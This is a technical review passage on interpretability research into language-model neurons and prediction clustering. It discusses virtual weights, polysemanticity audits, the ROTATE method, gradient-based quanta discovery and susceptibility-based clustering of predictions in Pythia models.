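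The direct effect of input token i on the score of next token j is the dot product e_i · u_j, where e_i is the embedding of i and u_j is the column for j in the unembedding matrix. The researchers call these products virtual weights. There are about 16.8 million of them, but they are all computed from the 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices, so a change that strengthens one connection also changes others. The researchers then replaced the feed-forward block with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the block using more interpretable features, and calculated similar weights for the rest of the model, bringing the total to about 331 million.

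In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" instead raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This is an interference weight, a connection that is irrelevant or harmful and exists only because the residual stream is so compressed. The attention and feed-forward paths also give their highest scores to wrong tokens, "ely" and "ATION" respectively. The model still predicts "E" because "E" is the only token that scores fairly high on every path.

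To find out which weights matter, the researchers estimated how far the predictions would move, in KL divergence, if a weight were removed. They call this the weight's effectiveness:

½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to each token's score, p is the model's probability for each token, and E is the average over the text. For a weight that affects only one token, the variance is a²p(1 − p). With invented numbers, a weight that adds 4 to the score of a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.00008, while one that adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. A large weight can thus have almost no effect if its target is never plausible. For example, the "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second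 place, behind "T".

They also measured helpfulness, which is how much the prediction error rises when a weight is removed. The main findings were:

- Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so size is a poor guide to what a connection is for.
- Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.
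- The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, though some harmful ones are also quite effective.
- There are more helpful virtual weights than the original model has parameters.

The last finding fits superposition well, although the researchers suspect that a better set of features would need fewer weights. But the evidence concerns connections that pass through the residual stream, and a model could have a crowded residual stream and still have neurons that each do one thing. The researchers assumed that neurons are polysemantic and replaced them with transcoder features for that reason.

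The study also shows a risk in identifying a neuron's tokens from its output weights alone, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Those weights affect the scores through the same narrow stream, so some of the tokens at the top of the list may be like "utions". But the weights were very helpful for one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest ones corresponded to pieces of Chinese characters.

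### Recursive generalization

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the standard view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish that view as a co-author of a 2020 paper on circuits in image models. Zvi Mowshowitz's review (2026) quotes the essay at length.

Cammarata's main example from language is a neuron that first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step slightly extended the one before. Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that the network had combined a fragment of spelling and a three-word phrase at random.

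In other cases, the triggers have more in common than they seem to. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali was also connected to "pr". Such a neuron has low token purity even though it follows a single pattern, because hardly any of the encoded strings share a token with the plain text.

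The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that fires on cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as evidence that networks combine unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. His reading also covers other images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

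Cammarata lists superposition as one of five possible reasons why a neuron looks polysemantic, along with poor tools, poor explanations, poor training and recursive generalization, but argues that it is rarely needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features, which lends some support to his view of neurons as usable units.

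### What the neuron audits counted

The essay also estimates how many neurons have one main meaning. Its figures are far higher than those from an OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on in 2023:

| Audit | Model | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with a sufficiently predictive explanation | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of a random 500 |
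| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The first two rows describe the same model but apply different criteria. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron based on text that activated it. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on other text, and the score depended on how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. The 1.7% are neurons that scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variance. A neuron could score lower because it had several meanings, because GPT-4 explained it badly, or because context affected how strongly it fired. For instance, in the "dogs" row of the earlier example, "forms of the word dog" summarizes the neuron well but doesn't reliably predict when it fires on "dogs".

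The 2026 figure includes any neuron whose triggers share one main meaning, even if nobody can predict its exact activations. Cammarata also had much better AI tools, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better explanations and an easier standard. Scoring the new explanations by the 2023 method could separate the two effects. Sample size is a smaller concern because the margin of error with 500 neurons is about four percentage points.

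The Qwen3-32B audit uses yet another unit. Qwen3-32B is an open model with 32 billion parameters, and its neurons have two sets of input weights. The activation is the product

σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where σ is a smooth function that is positive for most of the inputs that matter. Because the second factor can have either sign, so can the activation. When it is positive, the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, and when it is negative, the neuron subtracts it. Cammarata treats the two directions as separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

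A neuron whose two poles serve different functions can therefore count as two successes. If the audit covered both poles of every neuron, 90% would mean that both poles were clean in between 80% and 90% of neurons. GPT-2 XL has no such gate, and its activation function never goes far below zero, so its neurons effectively have only one pole. This is another reason not to read the table as a single rising series. Mowshowitz also warns against presenting the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

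Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters and argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons. If so, neurons in small models should be broader. Voita and colleagues found fewer token detectors in the smaller OPT models, which is consistent with this. GPT-2 XL, the smallest language model in these audits, has about 1.5 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as Pythia-14M. The 70% estimate may well be too high for the models in most of this research.

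### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

For the "iy" neuron, every step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, but the two ends have little in common. With enough steps, one could connect almost any two tokens, so an audit that accepts such chains may find a single meaning for nearly every neuron. As with token purity, it would help to know the chance level, which one could estimate by mixing triggers from different neurons, giving them to the same judge, and counting how often the judge still finds a common theme.

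Cammarata argues that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. This view has some support, since a neuron has only one output vector within a pole, so "diy" and "do it yourself" have the same kind of effect on later layers. But the same is true of neuron 1 in the table of word pairs, whose output is useful only in combination with another neuron's. To tell the two cases apart, one could ablate the neuron and compare how the predictions change after each trigger. One could also examine training checkpoints, since recursive generalization implies that related triggers appear one after another.

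Cammarata has also qualified his best-known example. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October still describes the InceptionV1 neuron as detecting cats and cars, but gives the V shape as their common feature. The disagreement is therefore partly about wording, since both sides can accept that the neuron responds to two kinds of object for a visual reason and still differ on whether to call that one meaning or two.

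Nanda also worries that we may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to rule out that it does something else, perhaps in combination with other neurons. The audits don't remove this worry, because a neuron with a "main job" may have other jobs, and Cammarata allows for offshoots and for some use of weak activations.

### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

It can be useful to list a neuron's triggers separately, whether or not they are related. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into vectors called vocabulary channels, which are tied to different sets of tokens. ROTATE finds these channels from the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

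Like the search for prediction neurons, it begins by multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by the unembedding matrix U. If the neuron is tied to a few tokens, most of the resulting numbers (one per token) are small and a few are very large. Kurtosis measures this:

Kurt(z) = mean of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers z. The kurtosis of a normal distribution is 3. If a neuron raised ten tokens out of 50,000 by the same amount and left the rest alone, its kurtosis would be about 5,000. If it raised two unrelated sets of ten tokens, the figure would be about 2,500. A vector for just one of the sets thus has a higher kurtosis than the mixture, which is why searching for high kurtosis can pull the sets apart.

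Real weights are less tidy, but kurtosis still tends to be higher in neurons tied to a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier research had tied to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers, in two models with 7 billion parameters. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE then repeats three steps:

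1. It looks for a vector v of the same length as w that has a high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. To do so, it minimises −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w), where λ sets the balance between the two aims.
2. It records v as a channel.
3. It masks the tokens that stand out most in that channel, so that the next round has to find others.

The second half of the formula keeps the search from ending at a high-kurtosis vector unrelated to the neuron. After 50 rounds, the channels together reproduce the direction of w with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

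The researchers applied ROTATE to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using versions of both models trained to follow instructions. To test a channel, a language model described it in words, then wrote 40 examples that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The channel counted as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. A second score, completeness, measures how much of the neuron's range of activation the channels explain. For comparison, the researchers also split the weights using features from existing sparse autoencoders, in two variants. The table gives the better of the two:

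| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Chance | Completeness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scores highest in every comparison, but in Gemma more than half of its channels fail the faithfulness test. Some of the failing channels may be interference, since the method uses only weights, and others may have poor descriptions. In Gemma, the researchers also tried a simpler method, repeatedly taking the top tokens of wU and masking them. It did no better than chance, so a neuron's token groups are not simply consecutive sections of its ranked token list.

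Ablation gives more direct evidence. The researchers removed a channel v, scaled to length one, by replacing the neuron's weight vector w with w − (w · v)v, which leaves the rest of the neuron unchanged. The neuron's activation fell on examples that matched the channel and mostly held steady on others. Similarly, removing a channel from the output weights stopped the neuron from promoting one concept but not the others.

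One neuron can thus contain several groups of tokens that can be removed separately. The groups may still be related, because the masking step pushes every new channel towards new tokens. ROTATE might well split "iy" from "yourself" even if the neuron learned one as an extension of the other. The number of channels also doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, because the researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance. The method can also handle neurons without a gate, such as those in GPT-2 and Pythia, but Avrahamy and colleagues tested it only on the two larger models.

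## Grouping predictions by their gradients

One can group a model's predictions, rather than its neurons, by putting two together if they seem to rely on the same weights. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why language models improve so steadily as they grow. They hypothesized that a model learns many separate skills, called quanta, and that a bigger model learns more of them. A quantum might be a single fact or a rule for continuing numbered lists. QDG is an attempt to find a trained model's quanta.

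### Why gradients might reveal a shared mechanism

The loss on a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss is a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.

If a model continued numbered lists with one set of weights and closed brackets with another, changing a bracket weight would not affect list predictions, so the gradients of list predictions would be zero for the bracket weights. Two list predictions would have nonzero gradient entries for the same weights, and those entries should have similar values if the weights did the same job both times. A list prediction and a bracket prediction would have no nonzero entries in common, so their gradients would be perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues therefore use the similarity of two predictions' gradients as a proxy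 for the similarity of the mechanisms behind them, though they call the proxy crude.

### The algorithm

They applied QDG to Pythia-70M, at that time the smallest model in its family:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile on which the model's loss is below 0.1 nats, which corresponds to a probability above 90%.
2. For each one, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights of the attention and feed-forward blocks.
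3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity C of every pair, which is the dot product of the two normalised gradients, and convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(C)/π. This is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
5. Divide the predictions into 400 groups by spectral clustering. This technique treats the predictions as a network in which more similar pairs have stronger links, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest.

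The first step leaves out tokens the model predicts badly, because the model may have no mechanism for predicting them. Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and QDG had trouble clustering them in early experiments.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and we wanted to group three predictions:

| Prediction | Gradient | Length | Normalised gradient |
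|---|---|---|---|
| A: "8" after "5, 6, 7," | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B: "12" after "9, 10, 11," | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| C: "time" after "Once upon a" | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The cosine similarity of A and B is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. For A and C it is 0, and for B and C it is 0.28. The angular similarities, in the same order, are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.59, so with two clusters, A and B go together and C is alone. Without the third step, B would be much closer to C than to A, because B and C both have short gradients. A gradient's length is a poor indicator of the mechanism, since gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident.

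### Most clusters share a predicted token

Michaud and colleagues inspected the clusters by hand and found that many, but not all, had a coherent theme. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually made for the same reason, so the clusters seem to have high token purity for predicted tokens.

The paper gives no purity score or chance level, however, and Gordon and colleagues point out that it doesn't include the full set of clusters. The chance level could be fairly high, since the clusters contain only 25 predictions on average.

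The paper also describes four of the 400 clusters that QDG found in the TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. Here the threshold was looser, at a loss of one bit, or a probability of 50%:

| Cluster | Text before the prediction | Predicted token |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | "Once upon a" | "time" |
| 75 | "A few moments later", "All of a sudden", "Soon" | Comma |
| 77 | "Jack answered," | Opening quotation mark |
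| 11 | A story that has already mentioned the noun | "door", "wagon", "letter" |

Cluster 31 is a fixed phrase, like "United States", so cluster 75 is more informative. Its input tokens include "later", "sudden" and "Soon", so its members share the comma and the reason for it. Only cluster 11 has no common token on either side.

Pythia-70M has a similar exception, a cluster for continuing number sequences. Its members are predictions of many different numbers, so their shared role is the only way to describe the group.

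Gordon and colleagues mention another exception, newlines in text with a fixed line width, for which their method also found a cluster. These predictions do share a token, the newline, but almost any word can end a line, and the newline depends on the length of the line so far. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of this task, notes that such text is common in source code, email archives and court rulings. The task is easy for people, who can see when a line is full, but a language model receives only a list of token numbers. The label "newline cluster" would be correct but would leave out the counting that the prediction requires.

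### How a shared token can make gradients similar

Two gradients may also be similar simply because the model is predicting the same token. The reason lies in how a gradient is built up. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, explain that the gradient of a weight matrix at one position is the outer product of two vectors, x and δ. The vector x is the matrix's input, and δ is the backward signal, which describes how the loss changes with the matrix's output. For predictions a and b, it follows that

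cos(gradient_a, gradient_b) = cos(x_a, x_b) × cos(δ_a, δ_b)

A full gradient sums such products over several positions and combines the results across many matrices, but the formula separates a matrix's input from the gradient passed back to it.

The backward signal starts at the unembedding matrix. If u_k is the vector for token k in that matrix, p_k is the token's probability and t is the correct token, the signal that enters the last layer is

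δ = Σ p_k u_k − u_t

The correct token has the coefficient p_t − 1, and the others have small positive coefficients. Suppose the model correctly predicts "time" in two places with 92% probability and spreads the remaining 8% evenly over ten other tokens, a different ten in each place. If all the token vectors had the same length and were perpendicular, the two signals would have a cosine similarity of 0.91. If the correct tokens were different too, the similarity would be 0.

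Michaud and colleagues excluded the gradients of the embedding and unembedding matrices, partly because these may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. But the predicted token still affects the other gradients. Katz and colleagues explain that the residual stream carries the initial signal back to earlier layers, so it contributes to the gradients of every feed-forward block. They studied how training stores information, not QDG, so their work doesn't show how much this affects the clusters.

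Two predictions of the same token can still have dissimilar gradients, because gradient similarity is the backward similarity multiplied by the input similarity. If cos(x_a, x_b) is 0.1, a backward similarity of 0.91 yields a gradient similarity of 0.09. This may be why the predictions in a cluster usually share a reason as well as a predicted token. But the input vectors partly reflect the token the model has just read, so a shared input token can also raise the similarity. In the "Once upon a" cluster, both factors should be high whatever mechanism produces the predictions.

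The number cluster suggests that gradients can be similar even when the predicted tokens differ. However, related tokens tend to have similar embeddings, as Katz and colleagues note, so two different numbers may still produce similar backward signals.

Michaud and colleagues also tested QDG on an artificial problem with 500 known subtasks. In each subtask, a small network has to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Each subtask also has its own input bit, which is turned on to indicate that subtask. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar, on average, than gradients from different ones. The answer is always 0 or 1, which isn't enough to distinguish 500 subtasks, so the gradients reflect more than the output. But the weights attached to a subtask's own input bit have nonzero gradients only when that bit is on, so some of the similarity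 may come from the shared input rather than a shared mechanism.

A better test for language models would compare pairs where the same token is predicted for different reasons, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for emphasis, with pairs where different tokens are predicted for the same reason. If the gradients follow the mechanism, they should be more similar in the pairs that share a reason.

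### Predictions that need several mechanisms

QDG puts each prediction in exactly one cluster, which makes sense only if each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of just one. If their hypothesis is right, this means most predictions depend on several quanta.

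They also chose the strict threshold because they expected predictions with a very low loss to be more likely to depend on a single quantum. But the threshold limits the clusters to the easy part of the model's task. Tokens with almost no loss are by far the most common, but they contribute little to the average loss, which comes mainly from tokens the model predicts badly.

Michaud and colleagues also had to choose the number of clusters, and they had no principled way to do so. Too few clusters combine separate skills, and too many split a single skill. Even in the artificial problem, the cluster sizes didn't match the known frequencies of the subtasks.

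The clusters don't identify any neurons or heads. Michaud and colleagues present them as examples of skills for others to study, not as explanations of how the model works.

### From clusters to circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a pipeline that takes raw text and finds thousands of circuits in Pythia-70M with almost no human input.

They tried clustering predictions by activations, attributions and gradients. For gradients, they used 100,000 predictions, ten times as many as Michaud and colleagues. A full similarity matrix would have had 10 billion entries, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection and used k-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre.

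To find a circuit for each cluster, they trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block and on the residual stream. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the loss on the correct token. They added up these effects over all positions in a text, averaged the totals over the cluster, and kept the features with the largest effects. They selected the connections between features in a similar way.

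Two of the circuits show how a cluster that looks uniform can combine several mechanisms. In cluster 475, the model always predicts "to" before a verb. One group of features responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Another responds to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". The two groups do not fully merge before they affect the output in the last layer. The cluster would have perfect purity by predicted token, and its members share a broad role, even though the model reaches the prediction in two ways.

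Cluster 382 continues number sequences. The first features in its circuit detect specific input tokens, such as "3", and later ones also respond to "iii" and "Three". Some features then recognise narrow patterns such as "A3 … A" and copy information from the "3". Others perform the general step from one item to the next, for many numbers and letters. Together, these two kinds of feature predict "4". The token detectors at the start of the circuit agree with a broader observation by Marks and colleagues that components in early layers typically handle specific tokens.

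The paper annotates only these two circuits in full, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating the clusters and circuits as an open problem. They measured how well such circuits work for a separate task, making verbs agree with their subjects, but report no such measure for the clusters. In the agreement task, fewer than 100 features and error terms (the parts of the activations that the autoencoders fail to capture) accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

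### Splitting gradients into shared parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, agree that different gradients reflect different active mechanisms, but object that "clustering gradients does not decompose them". Suppose one mechanism gives the gradient (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and a prediction that uses both has the normalised gradient (0.71, 0.71). This third gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the first two. A clustering algorithm has to group it with one of them or give it its own cluster, while a decomposition can describe it as a combination of both. If a model had ten mechanisms and used two at a time, clustering might produce a group for each of the 45 possible pairs, while a decomposition would need only ten parts.

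Their alternative, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, splits the weights themselves into components and trains them so that only a few are necessary for any one input. They tested it only on toy models.

Another option is to keep the gradients but split each one into parts. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) took the gradients of 5,000 training documents for Gemma-3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and approximated each one as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a shared set of 500. The clearest atoms corresponded to types of task, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar, rather than to subjects such as history.

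But most atoms were not clear. Rosser measured an atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the 20 documents that used it most, and only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1.

An atom is a direction in the space of weights, so one can test its causal effect by adding it to the model, a test that QDG lacks. An atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, although its coherence, the similarity of the gradients in its group, was only 0.103. An atom for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.647 but raised its behaviour only from 39% to 51%. Coherence is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an atom affects the model. Since Rosser used one gradient for each whole document, the atoms can't show whether predictions of the same token share a mechanism.

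## Grouping predictions by how the model responds to them

Susceptibilities use many settings of the weights close to the trained one, while a gradient describes the loss at a single setting. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities as a way to study language models, and Gordon and colleagues used them to sort predictions from Pythia-14M into 510 clusters. Because Gordon and colleagues' paper lists every cluster, it offers more evidence than the gradient studies on whether predictions group by token or by role.

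### Measuring a response

Suppose we want to know how much an attention head contributes to one prediction, such as "door" at a certain point in a story. Instead of ablating the head, we can make small random changes to its weights and see whether the changes that harm the model overall also harm this prediction. This takes four steps:

1. Starting from the trained weights w₀, draw many nearby settings w in which only this head's weights differ.
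2. For each setting, calculate φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), where L is the average loss over ordinary text. This is the harm to the model overall.
3. For each setting, also calculate ℓ_xy(w) − L(w), which is the loss on the one prediction compared with the average loss. Here ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y|x, w), where x is the context and y is the token that follows it.
4. Take the covariance of the two quantities and reverse its sign.

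The result is the susceptibility of the component C, in this case the head:

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. With four sampled settings and invented numbers, three predictions might look like this:

| Setting | φ_C | ℓ − L, first prediction | ℓ − L, second prediction | ℓ − L, third prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
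| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

Changes to the head that harm the model overall harm the first prediction more, so the head seems to support it. They harm the second prediction exactly as much as the average one. The third improves when the model gets worse overall, which suggests that the head normally makes it worse. Baker and colleagues use "expression" for a negative susceptibility and "suppression" for a positive one.

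The sampled settings come from a procedure that resembles ordinary training with random noise at every step. It visits a setting with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the second keeps them close to the trained weights. The numbers nβ and γ set the strength of each term. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used four runs of 100 settings each. Baker and colleagues take the mean of ℓ − L from separate runs in which all the model's weights vary, so the estimate isn't quite an ordinary covariance.

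This covariance is also proportional to the rate at which the average of φ_C would change if the pair (x, y) had slightly more weight in the training data. It therefore gives the model's response to a small change in its data without retraining.

Repeating the calculation for every component gives each prediction a vector of susceptibilities, with 32 entries in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues describe the components as attention heads, but they list 410 for Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, so their count must include other parts. The other 26 would match the model's 24 feed-forward blocks, embedding table and unembedding matrix. If so, one or both of the entries for the embedding table and unembedding matrix may depend quite directly on which tokens the model reads or predicts.

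### Evidence from a smaller model

Baker and colleagues first applied the method to a model with 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. They looked for the directions in which the susceptibility vectors varied most. The first direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads responded alike along this direction, which mainly separated the beginnings of words from the ends.

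The second direction accounted for much less of the variation, 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The same happened in all three further training runs. Susceptibilities can thus identify a known circuit.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) then tested whether this link between data and circuit is causal by retraining the small model with different weights on its training text. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed it or prevented it from forming.

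Even a single head could separate two uses of one token. In scientific papers, one head's susceptibility for "to" was positive when the token was an ordinary English word and negative when it was part of a typesetting command for an arrow. Another head's susceptibility for the slash differed between web addresses and phrases such as "saving/committing".

In the heads and texts that Baker and colleagues compared, a prediction's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss when they ablated the head. They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. But the result is also a reason for caution, because ablation, the usual test of whether a component matters, doesn't confirm the susceptibilities of individual predictions.

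### Why similar reasons should produce similar responses

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with modes, which are patterns in the text that link kinds of context to kinds of continuation. In their example of what follows a full stop, a hypothetical text has three equally common kinds of sentence ending. A capitalised word always follows the first kind, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third.

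A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table of probabilities into two modes. One is what the three endings share, namely that a capitalised word or a new line comes next. The other is the contrast between these two continuations. If both are equally likely after the third ending, the contexts have these scores:

| What follows the full stop | Shared mode | Contrast mode |
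|---|---|---|
| Always a capitalised word | 1 | 1.22 |
| Always a new line | 1 | −1.22 |
| Either | 1 | 0 |

The third context scores zero on the contrast mode because it gives no clue as to which continuation will come. The continuations have scores too, 0.71 each on the shared mode, and 0.71 and −0.71 on the contrast mode. Multiplying a context's score on mode α by a continuation's score on mode β gives a coefficient s_αβ(xy), and the susceptibility vector is a weighted sum:

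χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

Here χ_αβ is the model's response to a pair of modes, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average vector zero. The coefficients depend only on the text, and the responses depend only on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar coefficients and similar vectors.

Pythia-14M appears to have learned this contrast. It has several clusters of capitalised words after a full stop, including one for "However", "Thus" and "Therefore", and a separate cluster for new lines after a full stop. If it hadn't learned the contrast, its response to that mode would be close to zero, and these predictions would be closer together. Two predictions can therefore have similar vectors either because the reasons for them are similar or because the model doesn't respond to the difference.

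Each coefficient in the formula contains a score for the continuation, so a shared predicted token makes two vectors more alike, as it does with gradients. If we compared the coefficients for all the modes, two predictions of different tokens would have no similarity. They can have similar vectors only because the model responds to some modes much more than to others. A cluster with many different tokens is therefore better evidence about what the model has learned than a cluster with only one.

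This account of the clusters is still a hypothesis. Calculating the modes of real text would require the true probability of every continuation in every context, which nobody knows.

### Finding the clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 predictions from each of 13 parts of the Pile, which include computer code, court opinions, emails, scientific articles and automatically generated mathematics problems. They then grouped the 780,000 vectors as follows:

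1. Rescale the entries so that each component has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all predictions. Then subtract each vector's own mean, which removes the response that all components share.
2. Build a graph in which every prediction has an edge to its 45 nearest neighbours. Closer neighbours have stronger edges.
3. Choose a random prediction as a seed and rank the others by personalised PageRank. This is how often a random walk along the edges would visit them if it had a 0.1% chance of jumping back to the seed at every step.
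4. Go down the ranking and calculate the conductance of the group at each point. Cut the ranking where conductance is lowest.
5. Set the group aside and start again from a new seed, until less than 0.1% of the predictions remain.

Conductance measures how well a group is separated from the rest of the graph. To calculate it for a group S, we divide the total weight of the edges leaving S by the volume of S. We find the volume by adding up the edge weights at each member of S, so an edge inside S counts twice, once at each end. If S has more than half of the graph's total volume, we divide by the volume of the rest of the graph instead.

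Suppose a graph had only six predictions. A, B and C are asterisks for multiplication, with an edge between every two of them. D, E and F are asterisks for emphasis, also with an edge between every two. One more edge joins C and D, and all edges have a weight of 1. If the seed is A and the ranking is alphabetical, the conductance changes like this:

| Group | Edges that leave it | Volume of the smaller side | Conductance |
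|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The algorithm would cut after C and keep the three multiplication signs as a cluster. A random step from one of these signs would leave the cluster only one time in seven.

In the real data, most seeds at first fall in a dense central mass with no clear boundary. If the best cut keeps more than 99% of the ranked predictions, the algorithm discards them all without forming a cluster. It also discards a seed whose best group has fewer than 20 members. The final 510 clusters average 976 members, or about 498,000 in total, so at least 36% of the predictions belong to no cluster. The clusters cover the predictions that stand out most, which may not be typical of the rest.

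### What the clusters have in common

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labeled each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The main text describes a check of 30 random clusters and reports that in most of them, more than 90% of the examples fit a single theme. But the appendix that should contain this check covers only twelve clusters, with 30 examples from each, and the researchers had picked some of the twelve as illustrations. In seven of the twelve, more than 90% of the examples fit the theme. The weakest was a cluster of capital letters in names, where 15 of the 27 clear cases fit the theme.

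The paper gives no total for clusters with a single predicted token, but several of its tables give partial counts. A table of twelve selected patterns marks seven as having one predicted token, such as the exponent 2. Another lists 22 fixed phrases, including "based on" and "associated with", which account for 23 clusters. In each of these clusters, almost every member has the same predicted token and the same words before it.

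The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23. That is the entropy of about 3.4 equally common tokens if the researchers used natural logarithms, or 2.3 if they used bits. A typical cluster therefore seems to contain one token or a handful, though a few contain many.

The number of clusters probably overstates the number of patterns. "United States" and "associated with" each have two clusters, and "an" has three, two of which have almost identical labels. One cluster is labeled "Not clear".

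#### One token in several clusters

If predictions grouped by token alone, each token would have one cluster. But many common symbols have separate clusters for their different uses:

| Token | Uses in different clusters |
|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication; emphasis in formatted text |
| Full stop | Decimal point; end of a sentence |
| Slash | Fraction; date; web address or file path |
| Opening bracket | Function, as in f(x); option in a list, as in (a) |
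| Dollar sign | Start of a formula; end of a formula |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |

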